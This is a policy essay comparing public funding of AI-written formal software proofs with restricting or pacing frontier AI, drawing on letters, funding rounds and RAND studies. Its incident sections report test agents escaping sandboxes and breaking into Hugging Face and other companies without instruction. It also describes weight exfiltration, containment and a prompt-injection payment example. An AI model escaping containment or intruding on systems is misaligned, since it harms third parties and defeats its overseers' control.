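ARIA's call states that "speed from AI does not require trust in AI". Google DeepMind's work on the Signal protocol, published in November 2026, shows how people and AI can divide the work. The protocol encrypts messages in Signal, WhatsApp and Google Messages. According to ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026), researchers and AI models translated Signal's security goals into formal specifications, and human experts reviewed every one. AI agents then wrote more than six million lines of Lean, which Lean's proof checker confirmed. Other agents audited the result and selected about 1% of it for people to examine. If that means 1% of the Lean code, people had about 60,000 lines to examine.

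The project took four weeks, and DeepMind says expert teams have needed years for such a task. The team also put two old bugs back into a copy of Signal's code. In both cases the system proved that the altered code was insecure, which is some evidence that the specifications were strong enough to be useful.

People still have to trust the specifications. According to Inc. Russia, June Andronick and Gerwin Klein, who run the verification company Proofcraft, warn that developers may gain a false sense of security if AI writes the specifications too.

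Supporters also infer from AI's success in mathematics that it will succeed with software. Galois points to AI systems that helped solve long-standing problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Clark Barrett, a Stanford professor who co-founded the verification company &Truth, makes the same inference in a New York Times report by Metz. But Metz notes that training AI to verify code is much harder, because software is messier than mathematics and somebody must first define how it should behave. The Signal result is better evidence than any mathematical proof, since the code is in wide use. But cryptographers had spent years defining what such a protocol should guarantee, and few hospital booking systems have a comparable definition.

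### Verified software as a public good

Economists call something a public good if one person's use leaves no less for others and nobody can easily be shut out. A verified software library comes close if its developers publish it openly. ARIA uses the term "public-good value" without setting out the economics. Suppose 1,000 companies each lose £10,000 a year to flaws in the same library, and a proof that would prevent those losses costs £2m. Together the companies would recover the cost in about ten weeks. But no company would spend £2m to save itself £10,000 a year, and each would prefer to wait for another to pay. A government can solve this problem by paying for the proof out of taxes.

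PHP fits this pattern. Most websites depend on it, but OpenAI paid for the audit in which Calif found the October flaws.

ARIA estimates that a robust solution to attacks on code would be worth at least £1 trillion a year worldwide. It starts from a European Commission estimate that cybercrime cost the world £5 trillion in 2020, and estimates that attacks on code account for £1.5–2 trillion of that. The £1 trillion figure is therefore cautious given its inputs, but those inputs are old and rough, and the figure assumes complete success, with verified software in use everywhere.

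A small programme could be worth funding even if it fell far short of complete success. Suppose Britain bears 3% of the £1 trillion, or £30bn a year. ARIA's £20m would then pay for itself if it reduced British losses by one part in 1,500 for a single year. This assumes that attackers who can no longer exploit code do not switch to phishing, which would cancel some of the benefit.

Governments, like companies, can wait for each other to pay. ARIA typically requires more than half of each project's costs and staff time to be in the UK, so Britain gains jobs and expertise, but anyone can use the specifications and proofs. The public-good argument applies equally to a free fuzzing service or to paying maintainers of neglected open-source projects, so supporters of funding proofs also have to show that proofs protect more per pound than these alternatives.

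### Whether industry will pay anyway

An obvious objection is that private investors are already paying for this technology. Five companies that build AI systems for machine-checked proofs have raised at least $594m between them:

- Harmonic has raised $295m in total, according to Inc. Russia. It began with mathematics, and in October 2026 it extended its AI system to chip designs and to software written in C, with customers paying by use, as Soni, in *Robinhood CEO's AI startup Harmonic expands into software, chip design verification*, reports.
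- Axiom raised $200m in March 2026 at a valuation of $1.6bn, when it had about 20 employees. The Indian Express' *AI writes buggy code. A Silicon Valley startup wants to fix it* describes its backers as betting on demand for checking AI-written code.
- &Truth raised $70m in October 2026 for tools that would work across programming languages. It has not named its investors, according to Kim (2026), in *&Truth Raises $70 Million to Automate Formal Software Verification*.
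- Pramaana Labs raised $27m. It turns rules such as tax codes and clinical protocols into a formal language and checks answers against them, as Business Standard's *Pramaana Labs raises $27 million in seed funding led by Khosla Ventures* explains, so much of its work is not software security.
- Sequent raised $2.2m in November 2026, according to Dina (2026), in *Anthropic’s Series A lead investor, Jaan Tallinn, backs Sequent to mathematically prove*.

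At about $1.30 to the pound, the total is more than 20 times the budget of ARIA's call. More money may follow if the computer scientist Martin Kleppmann is right that AI will make formal verification mainstream, both because AI-written code needs stronger checks and because AI makes the tools easier to use (summarised in Willison, 2025). A subsidy might then pay for work that companies would have done anyway.

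Private money first funds verification for companies that would bear the losses themselves. These companies have so much to lose from one flaw that they don't need a subsidy. *Anthropic backer Jaan Tallinn backs Sequent* (Tech.eu, 2026) reports that Sequent will initially focus on smart contracts, programs that hold and move money on a blockchain. Its first paying customer is Curve, a cryptocurrency exchange, and Sequent has proved that no user can take more than a set limit from depositors in one type of Curve's pools.

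But Sequent's own history illustrates the public-good problem. Its chief executive, Charles Cooper, leads Vyper, a programming language for smart contracts. In 2021 he accidentally introduced a flaw into Vyper's compiler, and two years later attackers used the flaw to take more than $60m from Curve and others. According to Dina, the effort to prove the compiler correct began after the theft. Nobody had paid to verify it earlier, even though many projects relied on it and a flaw could cost them millions overnight.

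The Signal project is a counterexample, because DeepMind verified shared code at no cost to Signal and is releasing the specification and proof. But Google had its own reasons for doing the work, since its messaging app uses the protocol and the project advertised its AI. It is unclear whether Google will offer verification as a product, according to The Indian Express' *Google DeepMind used AI to test Signal’s encryption*. Swarat Chaudhuri, one of the researchers, said there was "a long distance to go" before the method could cover all the world's software. Because the project was a one-off demonstration, it is also unclear who will update the proof as Signal's code changes.

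Private investment therefore weakens the case for subsidising general-purpose proof tools, but has less effect on the case for verifying shared components that no company would profit from securing. ARIA's call is largely consistent with this distinction, since it excludes projects that would only build tools and requires a secure component as the main output.

### What the money would buy

A larger public programme would need more than computing time for AI. A formal-methods researcher set out a plan in 2026 for philanthropies that wanted to fund verification quickly, and governments could adopt much of it:

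- **Training.** An international fellowship would teach computer scientists to use AI-assisted verification on critical infrastructure, and online courses of two to three months would retrain working software engineers.
- **Placements.** Companies and city governments could apply for three or four verification engineers to work on their existing systems.
- **Reusable specifications.** Libraries of specifications would let many projects use the same carefully checked statement of what, say, a login system must do.
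- **Bounties.** Rewards would go to people who find soundness bugs, which cause a verification tool to accept a false proof.

The bounties address a weakness in the claim that nobody has to trust the AI. The researcher reported using an advanced AI model to look for soundness bugs in several popular tools, including Rocq and Verus, and finding confirmed bugs in all but one. This is one person's account, but the bounties would be a cheap way to test it.

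The plan rules out the simpler option of paying a few AI companies to generate verified replacements for popular open-source programs. Much of what those programs are supposed to do is recorded only in old emails, bug reports and the memories of their maintainers. An AI without this information could prove a replacement correct against the wrong specification, and users would lose features they relied on.

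Placing engineers in organisations would probably reach the fewest systems for the money. If each engineer cost £200,000 a year, including computing, £20m would pay for four engineers at each of 25 organisations for a year. Reusable specifications could help far more organisations, but only if engineers applied them to real software. Governments have an advantage over philanthropies because they can require verified components in their own contracts. Philanthropies can more easily spend abroad, which matters because hospitals and banks in Morocco, India and Mexico face the same attackers.

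### What slowing AI would give up

The Cato Institute opposes "outright bans" and wants frontier development to continue because attackers already have public AI models such as ARTEX. It cites the PHP flaws, and another flaw that AI found in Java less than a month later, as evidence that AI also protects people. It argues that these flaws might have led to worse outages without AI.

The advocates of formal verification do not adopt the position on restricting AI in Cato's article, which itself does not propose public spending on proofs. Galois makes no argument against limiting AI. ARIA's forecast that dangerous capabilities will spread is not an objection to limits. McHenry was urging the defence industry to adopt existing tools, and Buterin was responding to pessimism about secure code. Opponents of slowing AI can use these arguments to support verification, but cannot cite these advocates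 as opposing restriction.

Cato's examples support its claim that AI helps defenders, but they are weaker evidence against a pause. Calif found the PHP flaws with GPT-5.6 Sol, which defenders would still have if development stopped. Defenders would not get better models, but neither would attackers, unless they used foreign or open-weight models that the pause did not cover. Cato's argument therefore depends heavily on how many attackers could still get better models under a restriction.

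How much a pause in AI development would set back verification depends on how much today's AI can already prove. If systems like DeepMind's can verify most of the components that matter, engineers could spend years applying them and would lose little from a pause. If verifying operating systems and browsers requires much more capable AI, a pause could prevent those proofs while attackers continued to use the models they already have.

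## The case for restricting or slowing AI development

Supporters of restriction argue that governments should act on the AI models themselves, because defenders cannot fix the world's software as fast as the models improve. They also argue that the models can do harm even when nobody misuses them, and that hacking is only one of the dangers. Most worry mainly about people losing control of AI, so their proposals vary in how directly they address cyber risk.

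### Months for AI, decades for software

In early 2026 AISI estimated that the length of the hacking tasks a model could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, it would grow about 34-fold in two years. Software changes far more slowly. Banks and governments still run COBOL, and the errors behind the PHP emergency had been in the code for decades. If a restriction stretched the doubling time to a year, task length would grow only fourfold in two years, and defenders would have more time to patch, replace or verify their software.

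AI companies accept much of this reasoning. OpenAI's open letter *A call for collective action on cyber defense* warns that AI-enabled attacks will become far more widespread within months and that defenders have "a limited window". But it calls for a surge in defence and does not mention slowing AI development, because AI also gives defenders new ways to fix old weaknesses.

Taken literally, the argument about time supports a much longer delay than most people propose. If replacing the world's software takes 20 years, one or two extra years will not be enough. A more modest and more defensible claim is that a year or two could let organisations fix the systems whose failure would do the most damage. That would work only if organisations used the time and attackers' models also improved more slowly.

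### AI models that broke into other organisations

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and tools. There were more than 1,200 agents, according to dpa-AFX's *AI Experts Want AI Models Cut Off From Internet*. AI Safety Newsletter's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that the models were loose on the internet for several days before OpenAI noticed, and that they also entered other companies' systems, though nobody had told them to.

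Anthropic then reviewed its records of more than 141,000 test runs and found three cases, the earliest in April, in which its Claude models had broken into real companies. The Greek outlet Infocom reports that a testing partner had mistakenly left its environment connected to the internet. Two of the companies learned of the intrusion from Anthropic. Meta confirmed a similar case in August. Anthropic's three cases amount to about one in 47,000 runs, but the rate may be much higher among runs that had a working connection. Companies also run so many tests that even rare failures will recur.

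These incidents matter to the policy dispute because they involved rogue AI agents, whereas people usually picture a human attacker using an AI tool. Staged release can keep a new model away from criminals, but most of these breaches happened during testing, inside companies that had strong reasons to prevent them. Verified software would resist a rogue agent as well as it resists a person, if the proof covered whatever the agent attacked.

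Experts disagree about what went wrong. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, attributes the incidents mainly to engineering failures, according to *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026). Anthropic's breaches partly support his view, since somebody had left a connection open. But a faulty sandbox (the closed environment in which developers test a model) doesn't explain why the agents attacked strangers' systems once they got out.

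### The scientists' letter on isolation

On 13 October 2026 several hundred scientists, including Hinton and Bengio, published an open letter on AI models that can carry out cyberattacks. dpa-AFX counted 463 signatories from 34 countries, and Infocom later counted 499. They made three recommendations:

- Organisations that develop, deploy or test such models should adopt "high-assurance containment systems" at once, and at first should cut the models off from outside networks by default.
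- Governments and experts should set up an international body to write standards for giving models wider access safely.
- Organisations should report containment failures to that body, which would eventually make them public.

Of the main proposals, this one targets cyber risk most directly. It restricts where a model can act but leaves companies free to train more capable ones. The signatories blame both the models' behaviour and their developers' carelessness. They want more research on alignment, the work of making AI systems behave as their developers intend, and they call some of the breaches "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices", as *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI* reports.

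Isolation would help most during testing. It would be much harder to apply after release, because a model that defends a live network has to be connected to it. Britain's Cyber Shield, for example, could not use isolated agents. This is presumably why the letter treats isolation as a starting point until standards exist. Isolation also does nothing about criminals who run open-weight models on their own machines.

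Formal verification could provide some of what the signatories want. Engineers could try to prove that nothing inside a sandbox can reach anything outside except through listed channels. A sandbox is small compared with the programs that run inside it, and this specification is fairly clear. However, the proof would not have helped Anthropic's testing partner, because a model can still get out of a correct sandbox if the wrong channel is on the list.

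### Dangers beyond hacking

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei (2026) lists loss of control over AI systems, bioterrorism and serious economic disruption as risks besides cyberattacks. Even perfectly verified hospital software would not protect people from an engineered disease. A limit on training could reduce all these risks together, because they come from the same general-purpose models.

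Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro proposed extending formal verification to biology by requiring machines that make DNA to prove that each sequence is safe for people. Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, answered that this would take "a thousand years of progress in microbiology", since scientists do not yet know what much of the body's own genetic material does and so cannot write the specification for such a proof.

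AI's wider dangers are a good reason not to treat verified software as a complete AI policy, but they are much less useful for deciding how to reduce cyber risk. A minister could support limits on AI because they were very worried about engineered diseases, and still think formal verification was the best protection against hacking.

### Whether verified tools could replace general AI

In his October 2024 talk, Hatfield-Dodds also discussed a bolder idea, that people could use AI to build verified tools instead of building generally capable AI at all. He maintains Hypothesis, a software-testing library with about a million users, and was speaking for himself, not his employer. He said that he broadly favoured verified tools as one part of a larger effort, but gave two reasons why they are no substitute for work on the safety of general AI.

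Explicit software, in which programmers write out every rule, will perform worse than machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best. Nobody has written a good set of rules for recognising a face or summarising a contract. People will therefore keep using general AI for some tasks, and society will still have to deal with its risks.

This objection is weak against the narrower aim of reducing cyber risk. Login servers, web browsers and payment systems are already explicit software, so a verified replacement does not have to compete with a neural network. The objection does apply where an organisation puts a language model inside such a system. If an AI assistant reads a company's email and can make payments, an attacker might still get the assistant to pay a false invoice by sending a well-written message, even if engineers have verified all the ordinary code around it.

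His other reason is that a tool easily becomes an agent. If a company releases an AI that only answers questions, a user can ask it which action would be best, have it write the answer as commands for a robot, run the commands and ask again. A few lines of code can automate this loop, so selling AI only as a tool does not prevent users from turning it into an agent.

A verified login server cannot become an agent in this way because it gives no advice, but the AI that wrote its proof might. That AI is often a general model, and its skill at proofs can also help an attacker. When DeepMind's system proved that altered Signal code was insecure, it also confirmed that an attacker had something to exploit. Hatfield-Dodds' point therefore applies more to how engineers produce verified software than to the software itself, so a government that pays for AI-written proofs still needs a policy on the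 models that write them.

### What "Pacing the Frontier" asks for

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI traced the Hugging Face attack to its own agents, employees of the leading AI companies published a short letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatories at launch (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*) and soon had 1,224. The signatories warn that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than people can understand or control. They ask the US government to support international work on the technology and institutions that would let governments control the speed of automated AI development.

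The signatories agreed that the world should have the option to slow AI development, but they were not asking anyone to slow down yet. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, which reproduces the text, thinks this is why so many people could sign. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both signed, and Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter. By one count that Mowshowitz quotes, the signatories made up 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. These shares are a poor guide to what most employees think, because they rely on LinkedIn's staff numbers and the organisers seem to have concentrated on senior people.

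Fortune (2026) calls the letter's wording careful and slightly vague, and the letter does not specify the tools. One signatory, Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, wanted American companies to start by being more open about what they train and how they use their models internally. Countries would then need ways to check each other's compliance. Fortune reports that Washington had already interrupted access to particular models. Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI delayed the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials raised concerns about its capabilities. These measures applied to individual models, whereas the signatories wanted something that could slow the whole field.

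Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could destroy humanity, thought the letter was too weak. He objected in particular to its suggestion of using extra time to "develop security measures", which he considers futile once AI systems are improving themselves in earnest. If he is right, neither verified software nor a brief delay would be enough.

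### Amodei's three steps

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. He wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. His second reason was the Hugging Face incident. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

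He offers the forecast as a worry and does not explain how he arrived at it. His window runs from March to September 2027, so it is too early to tell whether he is right. The damage he fears would be extraordinary for a single incident, but it is smaller than the £1.5–2 trillion that ARIA roughly estimates attacks on code already cost each year. He also expects the possible damage to grow as models improve.

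His plan has three steps:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each leading company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they could check its safety practices and report incidents. Bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks in the same way.
2. **Coordination among democracies.** Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Competition law may forbid rivals to make such agreements, so they would need a government's support.
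3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* describes four levels of ambition, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause.

Amodei wants the extra time mainly for research on AI, not for replacing old software. He thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. Researchers can learn far more from current models, and he believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. This research might prevent further incidents like the one at Hugging Face, but it would do less to stop a criminal whose model follows his instructions perfectly.

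The plan also has two aims that are in tension. Amodei wants American companies to slow down, but he also wants democracies to stay as far ahead of China as possible, partly through limits on chip exports. TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development* reports that he thinks this lead provides the time that makes pacing possible, and that he considers a global pause unlikely. Chinese leaders have little reason to join an agreement that would keep them behind.

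Checking compliance would be harder still. Amodei cites as a model the SALT agreements, which limited American and Soviet nuclear missiles. The New Indian Express points out that satellites could count missiles, but a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where it is answering users' questions. Embedded evaluators could tell the difference, but only in countries that let them in.

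On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing. Anthropic would begin with a small speed limit of its own. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it would not use that model for research on making later models more capable. *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) notes that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, and that Anthropic was also delaying the main training of its next model by at least six weeks.

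These periods are short compared with how quickly AI hacking ability is growing. AISI estimates that the length of hacking tasks AI models can complete doubles about every 143 days. Fourteen days is about a tenth of that time, and six weeks is less than a third. The 14-day wait also does not stop work on the next model, since researchers can keep working with older models.

### Proposals for a halt

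Olle Häggström had argued that Amodei's first essay did not go far enough, and he thought the second was even worse. He had compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, with Amodei proposing to slow to about 50. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) revises that figure to 85 and repeats that the driver has to stop. Häggström assumes, for the sake of argument, that rapid self-improvement takes six more generations of models to reach some critical level. Anthropic's waits would then total 84 days. The 60- to 90-day waits that Amodei wants in law would total 12 to 18 months, a much more serious delay but still far from a halt.

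The best-known call for a prohibition is an October 2025 statement from the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The ban would last until there was strong public support and "broad scientific consensus" that developers could build it safely and controllably. BetaKit's *Canadian AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton join global call* reported more than 1,500 signatories soon after publication, and AI Safety Newsletter later reported more than 50,000.

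The statement lists dangers ranging from the loss of jobs and civil liberties to human extinction, but it covers cyberattacks only implicitly, under risks to national security. A ban of this kind might leave much of the cyber risk in place. GPT-6 Astra took over AISI's hardest test network even though it doesn't outperform people at everything, so companies could obey the ban and still sell models that hack well. A halt to all frontier training would go further, but existing models would remain in use.

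Supporters of a halt are often open about its drawbacks. One group of researchers has drafted the full text of an international agreement to prevent superintelligence until people can develop it safely. They acknowledge that the agreement would sacrifice useful AI and America's technological lead, create some openings for authoritarian abuse and hurt financial markets. They think the race towards superintelligence is more dangerous than all of this. These drawbacks would be much harder to justify if the only goal were to reduce hacking.

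Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He thinks developers can build powerful AI safely, and that stopping would deny people great benefits and might let authoritarian states build it first. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports pacing but complains that Amodei asserts his optimism more than he argues for it.

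### Whether AI companies are serving themselves

Amodei leads Anthropic, which would profit from some forms of restriction. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei proposed slowing the race. Karpf objects to letting the industry police itself, though he also thinks the race is likely to lead to the worst outcomes.

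Critics can also draw on the economist George Stigler, who argued that industries generally acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. A large company can afford auditors and evaluators more easily than a new rival can. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, made a similar charge about countries. It described Amodei's plan as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies".

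The companies reply that none of them can slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares their position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would be better off if all held back, but each gains by racing, whatever the others do. The New Indian Express summarises a model of a two-player race that allows for other cases. In one, which the researchers call Trust, both players prefer to pause but each fears that the other will not. Embedded evaluators might be enough in that case, because each company would keep its promise if it could see the other keeping its own. In a prisoner's dilemma, a company would still gain by cheating, so a government would have to enforce the agreement with penalties.

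Amodei also says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. This is his own account, although outsiders can watch its commitments on evaluators and the delayed training run. These commitments do not seem to have alarmed investors. Parekh reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading after Amodei announced the speed limit.

A proposal from a self-interested company could still make people safer, but the company's motives are a reason to look closely at who would write the rules. Suspicion of self-interest is most plausible for Amodei's second step, because an agreement among leading companies to limit progress could also protect them from competitors. It is much less plausible for the isolation letter's proposal, which would impose new costs on those companies, or for a full halt, which would end the work their investors are paying for.

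## The case for doing both, and the case for cheaper defences

Some supporters of formal verification also want limits on AI. They think a delay would give engineers time to replace weak software, and that proofs could make the limits harder to evade. Other people would spend any additional money on ordinary defences rather than either policy, because they expect those defences to prevent more harm per pound.

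### Using a pause to build verified systems

Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, signed the 2023 open letter that asked AI companies to pause training their most powerful models for at least six months. He later said that the letter had started a useful discussion but had not slowed development. Goldhaber and Omohundro (2024) argue in *Provably Safe AI* that a pause would be unstable, because other countries could speed up while one paused. Omohundro told a reader of the essay that a pause would therefore bring only a short delay, with lasting value only if people used it to build provably safe systems.

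The essay's most hopeful scenario did not happen. In it, developers adapted Meta's Llama 4 in 2025 to turn existing programs into verified replacements, and the world's software flaws then rapidly disappeared. The essay was closer when it suggested that within two years an AI tool might produce verified software from a specification in an afternoon. That was too optimistic, since DeepMind's Signal project took four weeks, but it was right about the direction.

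Goldhaber and Omohundro also expected a major AI-powered attack to create sudden demand for secure infrastructure, and urged people to have plans ready. In October 2026 the British government announced new funding within days of the PHP shutdowns, but earmarked none of it for formal verification.

Their advice to prepare for future AI tools rather than build large systems with current ones complicates the case for a pause. If proofs are about to become much cheaper, a government could sensibly pay for specifications now and most of the proofs later. But a pause that held AI at its present level would also delay the cheaper proofs.

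One reader with a cryptography background doubted the whole programme, because his field had taken decades to define concepts that seemed much simpler. His objection applies to ordinary software too, since even a login system needs a precise definition of what an attacker can do. Another critic offered to bet up to $10,000 against some of the essay's projects, including a mechanical lock that is provably impossible to pick. His doubts about physical devices apply less to software, because engineers don't need to model metal and springs.

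Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, leads the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2025 call to ban superintelligence. In his talk *Provably Safe AI* (Tegmark, 2025), which has the same title as the essay, he proposes using the most powerful future models to discover new algorithms and write them out as verified software. People would then run the software instead of the models. In what he calls "vericoding", a person writes the specification and an AI writes the code and the proof. In his group's tests, this succeeded for 82% of tasks in Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. These rates give little information about the quality of the specifications, and Tan's experiments with Dafny showed how easily a model can exploit a weak one.

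Tegmark also conjectures that smarter models will be able to turn a larger share of what they know into code. He supports this with the analogy that cats can't code, while people can write down a modest part of what they know, but he offers no experiment. His plan also requires someone to train and run the powerful models, even if the public never uses them. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during testing, so keeping a model from the public does not make it safe. Its developers would still have to confine it while it wrote the code.

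### How proofs could help enforce restrictions

Any rule about who may use a model depends on securing its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. A thief who copies them can run the model without its safeguards. *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026), from the American research institute RAND, describes data centres that would protect weights against the most capable state attackers. Engineers would divide the system into separate parts, connect some of them with data diodes, which let data flow in only one direction, and formally verify the rules by which the parts communicate. They would also leave out every unnecessary feature, which makes proofs easier.

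RAND says organisations could build such data centres with existing technology and recommends starting on detailed designs and prototypes. But the data centres would have limited connections, fixed software and restricted physical access, so RAND recommends them only for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. A government could use one to hold a model it considered too dangerous to release, but a company with millions of customers probably could not run its main service this way.

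*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) proposes several other uses of proofs in AI companies' own systems. One is a verified limit on how much data a machine can send out. If a model's weights take up one terabyte and the limit is one gigabyte a day, copying them all out would take 1,000 days, whether the thief was a person or the model itself. A gigabyte holds roughly 250 million tokens of English text, so researchers could still use the model, but a large commercial service would soon reach the limit.

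Another proposal is for operators to state which machines may communicate and then prove that the network's settings comply. This could catch mistakes that a proof of the sandbox's code would miss. Anthropic's testing partner, for example, had left a connection to the internet open. Checking the settings against a rule that no test machine may reach the internet would have revealed this before the test began.

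The agenda also suggests verified audit logs. An evaluator inside a company could then be more confident that nobody had removed entries from its records, which would make pacing agreements easier to monitor. But the evaluator would still need to know that the company had installed the logging system in every data centre. Goldhaber and Omohundro also imagine chips that run only approved models, so that hardware could enforce treaties. That would require chipmakers to cooperate and would not affect chips that people already own. Many of the technologies that states would need in order to check each other's AI development do not exist yet or have not been seriously tested.

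Even perfect security for an advanced model's weights would not protect all the know-how behind it. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, point out that some of this know-how can leak through a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen. A rival who learns enough of it can train a similar model without stealing anything from a data centre.

### A low score for cost-effectiveness

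The experts behind the agenda ranked formal verification of security properties ninth in importance for AI security, out of 68 candidate projects. It did much worse on cost-effectiveness, which Gekker and colleagues calculated as:

cost-effectiveness = average importance ÷ (average effort × (number of existing efforts + 1))

The experts gave formal verification a score of 35.2 for importance, but its cost-effectiveness score was only 0.03. The project with the highest cost-effectiveness score, a public collection of security guidance and training materials, scored 2.29, about 75 times as high. Its importance score was 8.75, about a quarter of formal verification's.

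The calculation is rough. Fourteen people attended the workshop that rated importance, and seven others rated effort, which includes organisational difficulty as well as money. The researchers also converted the five-point importance scale so that a score of five counted ten times as much as a four. The gap is large enough that it would probably remain even if the estimates contained a good deal of error. But it concerns proofs that an AI cannot take particular actions, such as copying itself out of a data centre, and not the value of verifying a login server or a web browser.

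The paper discloses that several of its authors have commercial interests. Irregular sells red-team testing, and standards for such testing ranked second for cost-effectiveness. One author co-founded a company that could benefit from the recommendation on formal verification. RAND told its independent reviewers about these interests and asked them to look for bias.

Ordinary controls can also protect model weights. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) lists 262 controls against organised criminals and dishonest insiders, which companies are meant to introduce in stages within 6 to 12 months. A company that lacks these controls would gain little from a proof, because a thief could steal the weights more easily another way. Proofs become more valuable when the likely attacker is a hostile state or a very capable AI.

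### Whether the two policies compete

Funding formal verification and restricting AI compete only slightly for public money. Governments pay for testing and enforcement, but companies bear most of the cost of a delay. Britain's extra £120m for AISI is six times the size of ARIA's funding call, but it mainly pays for tests and standards, which would be useful with or without a pause.

Experts are harder to share, because a person who is proving that a sandbox has no unlisted exits can't spend that time verifying a web server. ARIA's blue teams may employ fewer than 25 people between them. The same people also move between the field's few large institutions. Kathleen Fisher, for example, worked at DARPA, then RAND, then ARIA (The Cognitive Revolution podcast, *The Great Security Update*). If AI companies hired many more verification engineers to protect their models, hospitals and open-source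 projects could find it harder to get help, at least until universities trained more people.

Politicians can consider both policies in one package. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, suggest that the United States prepare for pacing while investing in technologies that help society withstand AI-driven disruption. They are unsure whether the benefits of pacing would outweigh the harms, so they look for measures that would be worthwhile either way. They use "verification" to mean checking that countries keep their agreements, which is different from proving software correct.

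Their version of pacing would encourage AI companies to move resources from the riskiest research to work that makes further automation safer or spreads the benefits of existing AI. If that work included verifying critical software, it would answer Omohundro's concern about wasting the extra time. They also worry that a political backlash could produce badly designed measures, such as broad bans on new data centres. Such a ban could leave verification projects short of computing power, so anyone who wants both policies has good reason to care how a restriction is designed.

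### Cheaper ways to reduce the risk

Many attacks succeed because an organisation skipped a basic precaution. RAND's *Tipping the Cyber Balance* (2026) describes a major attack that began at a remote access portal without multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. A senator said the attack "could have been stopped with cybersecurity 101". Proving the portal's code correct would not have stopped an intruder with a stolen password, because code that met its specification would still have accepted that password.

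DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge gives the clearest price for automated repair. The organisers planted flaws in widely used open-source programs, and each team's AI system had to find and fix them without human help. In the August 2025 final, the seven systems worked on about 54 million lines of code. According to DARPA, they found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43. They also found 18 flaws that the organisers had not planted, and produced patches for 11. The systems took 45 minutes on average to submit a patch, and a task cost about $152.

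At that price, ARIA's £20m would pay for about 170,000 tasks. But the $152 excludes the two years teams spent building their systems, and not every task led to a repair. The contest was also best suited to flaws that make a program fail in a way a computer can detect. A flaw that lets the wrong person log in without causing such a failure would be much harder to find this way.

Mozilla made 423 fixes to Firefox in a month, or about 14 a day, which shows what similar methods can do in a mature product with a large security team. Many open-source projects depend on a few volunteers, who could not check that many bug reports, let alone write and release the patches. Firefox also updates itself on most computers, whereas PHP's users often have to install fixes themselves.

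The 423 fixes alone do not show how many flaws remain. Mozilla would learn more by repeating the search with each new AI model. If each model found fewer serious flaws than the last, the browser would probably be getting safer. If each one found hundreds more, Galois would have a stronger case that defenders will never finish patching.

The Institute for Progress, the Washington think tank where Fist and Khan work, published a more ambitious plan, The Great Refactor, in 2025. It proposes a $100m organisation that would use AI to translate 100 million lines of open-source code into Rust by 2030, at about $1 a line. Safe Rust would probably have prevented both PHP memory errors without anyone having to prove the interpreter correct. But the price is a target, and no one has translated code on this scale. A faulty translation can introduce new bugs, and programmers can mark parts of a Rust program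 as "unsafe", which turns off some of the compiler's protection.

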